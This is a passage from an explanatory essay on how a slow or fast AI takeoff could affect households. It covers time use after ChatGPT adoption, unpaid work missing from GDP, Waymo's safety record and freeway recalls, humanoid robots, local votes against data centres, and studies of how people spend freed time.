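Blank and colleagues also studied what people do with the time AI saves, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that households that started using ChatGPT spent as long as before on productive tasks, such as studying and looking for jobs, but much longer on online leisure, whose share of browsing time rose by about 30 percentage points. They infer from a model of how people divide their time that ChatGPT made the productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

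Those numbers are probably less reliable than they look. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared households by the share of their 2021 browsing on sites that a chatbot could partly replace. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The method therefore attributes the whole difference in later browsing to these extra adopters, about one household in forty. If anything else caused part of that difference, the estimate of ChatGPT's effect would be far too large. The browsing records also leave out phones.

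### What GDP leaves out

GDP includes the price of a restaurant meal, but for a home-cooked meal it includes only what the cook bought, such as the ingredients. Unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare would have made up 16% of US GDP in 2024 if GDP had included them, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*. If AI let households do 10% more of this work with the same effort, the gain would be worth nearly 2% of official GDP but wouldn't be included in it.

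GDP can even fall when AI helps people at home. If someone fills in a tax return with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls by $300, at least until they spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues don't put a value on household use either, so even their extreme scenario omits it.

To estimate the value that GDP misses, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. In an online update, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen put the total at $183 billion by July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

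The offers were hypothetical, and the median user wanted only about $11. If every user wanted that amount, the March total would be about $16 billion, so most of the estimated value comes from a minority of keen users. The estimate also includes use at work, so it is too broad to measure AI's value in unpaid household work. PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) focuses on household activities, but the figure in its title is what AI could be worth to American households, not what it is worth now. Meta, which offers an AI assistant, sponsored the report.

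### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long a physical change can take after a successful demonstration. A Stanford University car won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. In 2009, Google started the project that became the company Waymo. Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the race. It began taking passengers on freeways five years later.

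Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is about 16 rides a day for each of its 4,488 cars. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so they cover that distance in less than an hour.

On that record, Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the US government. It also raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

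Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so results from older miles may not apply to the current version. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, where Waymo had problems in November 2026.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after three of them entered a freeway construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

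Waymo then recalled its whole fleet twice on the same day. One recall was about cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem that a software update had already fixed. The other was about closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, as Rivers explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo counted 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

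Better AI could shorten the wait for a software fix, but someone still has to show that the new version is safe. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new system would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without such a crash before its developer could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. If each car drives 150 miles a day, a company with 100 cars would take more than two and a half years to cover that distance, while a fleet of Waymo's size would take about three weeks. A physical technology may therefore progress most slowly in its first years, even if AI is advancing quickly.

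### Household robots

Household robots are much further behind. The Norwegian-American company 1X has put a humanoid robot called NEO on sale for $20,000, or $499 a month. In July it was planning to bring NEO to American homes at the end of 2026 (Mielnik, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). But NEO can't yet do housework by itself. As of October, it relied on a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). Buyers therefore lose some privacy, because the operator can see inside their homes.

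Few humanoid robots do useful work. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 worldwide last year but only a few thousand are really working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one businessman's guess, but sales figures also suggest a small market. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, reported revenue of only $174,362 for the first half of 2026.

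Putting a robot in a tenth of American homes would take about 13 million robots. If factories made 20,000 in the first year and doubled production annually, they would reach that total in the tenth year, or in the fourth if production grew tenfold each year. Even with that extraordinary growth, most families would still do their own housework throughout a three-year takeoff.

### Slow and fast takeoff compared

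Medical advice could improve as soon as AI models do, since people already ask chatbots about their symptoms. New treatments would still have to wait for trials. Hospitals could test promising drugs as they appeared in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one AI might propose hundreds in a year, far too many for the available clinics and trial volunteers. Patients could then read about a likely cure years before a doctor could prescribe it, and governments would face great pressure to allow it early.

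Transport would change slowly whether takeoff was fast or slow if people kept buying their own cars. Americans own nearly 300 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take around 18 years even if every new one drove itself. Robotaxis could change transport sooner because each serves many people. But Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A city that switched to robotaxis quickly could end up with safer streets but worse traffic, whereas a slow takeoff would give it time to charge for empty trips.

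An AI agent could handle housework that doesn't need hands, such as comparing insurance policies, booking a plumber and ordering groceries, as soon as people trusted it with a bank card. In a fast takeoff, a family might have a very good AI household manager for several years before a robot could clean the bathroom. In a slow takeoff, the manager and the robot might arrive closer together relative to the length of the takeoff, because factories would have more time to increase robot production.

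Free time could change fastest, because AI can provide games, films and conversation through a screen. If AI companions become more engaging over twenty years, parents can learn from how they affected older children. In a fast takeoff, a far more absorbing companion could reach hundreds of millions of phones in a week, before anyone had studied its effect on friendships.

But even services that reach people through a phone need data centres, so local voters have some control over the pace of change. On 3 November 2026, residents of ten American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that opponents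 worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

Places that hold such votes probably have more opponents than average, so the results don't show that most Americans would reject a data centre. Developers can also build elsewhere. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to offer towns cheaper electricity or a share of the revenue. In a fast takeoff, they would want many sites at once, and people could be facing layoffs during construction. That might turn a dispute about water into a wider backlash against AI.

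### What would people do with less paid work?

If pay kept up with productivity, people could take some of AI's benefits as shorter hours. When output per hour rises by 2% a year, a 40-hour week can shrink to 32 hours in about 11 years without losing output. At 15% a year, the same change takes less than two years, which would leave little time to rearrange school hours, childcare and shift patterns.

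When working hours fall, people seem to spend much of the extra time on leisure. Japan cut its standard working week around 1990, and South Korea did so in the early 2000s. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2012) compared time diaries from before and after the cuts. The freed hours went to leisure and personal care, including sleep, and the average person did no more housework than before.

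Losing a job frees more time but takes away the pay. In *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis found that Americans spent roughly 30% of the lost working hours on unpaid work at home and 50% on leisure, mostly sleep and television. They spent only 2% to 6% looking for work. For someone who had worked 40 hours a week, that would mean about 12 more hours of housework, 20 more of leisure and an hour or two of job hunting.

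How good free time feels also depends on who else has it. Young and Lim found in *Time as a Network Good* (2014) that unemployed Americans, like workers, feel better at weekends, when friends and family are free. A fast takeoff might be less lonely than a slow one, because many people would have weekdays free at the same time.

But being out of work alongside other people isn't enough if money is short. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their income at about the same time. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found in *Marienthal* (1933) that people withdrew from activities they now had plenty of time for. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Many men could hardly say how they had spent their days, while women still had a full day of housework.

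Cash payments could prevent the poverty, and small ones don't seem to change people's routines much. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one or two hours less per week than a comparison group, and leisure increased more than any other use of time. The payments were temporary and too small to live on, so most people had good reason to keep their jobs. Retirement is more like having a secure income without work, but most retired people have had decades to prepare for it, while a 35-year-old in a fast takeoff might have months.
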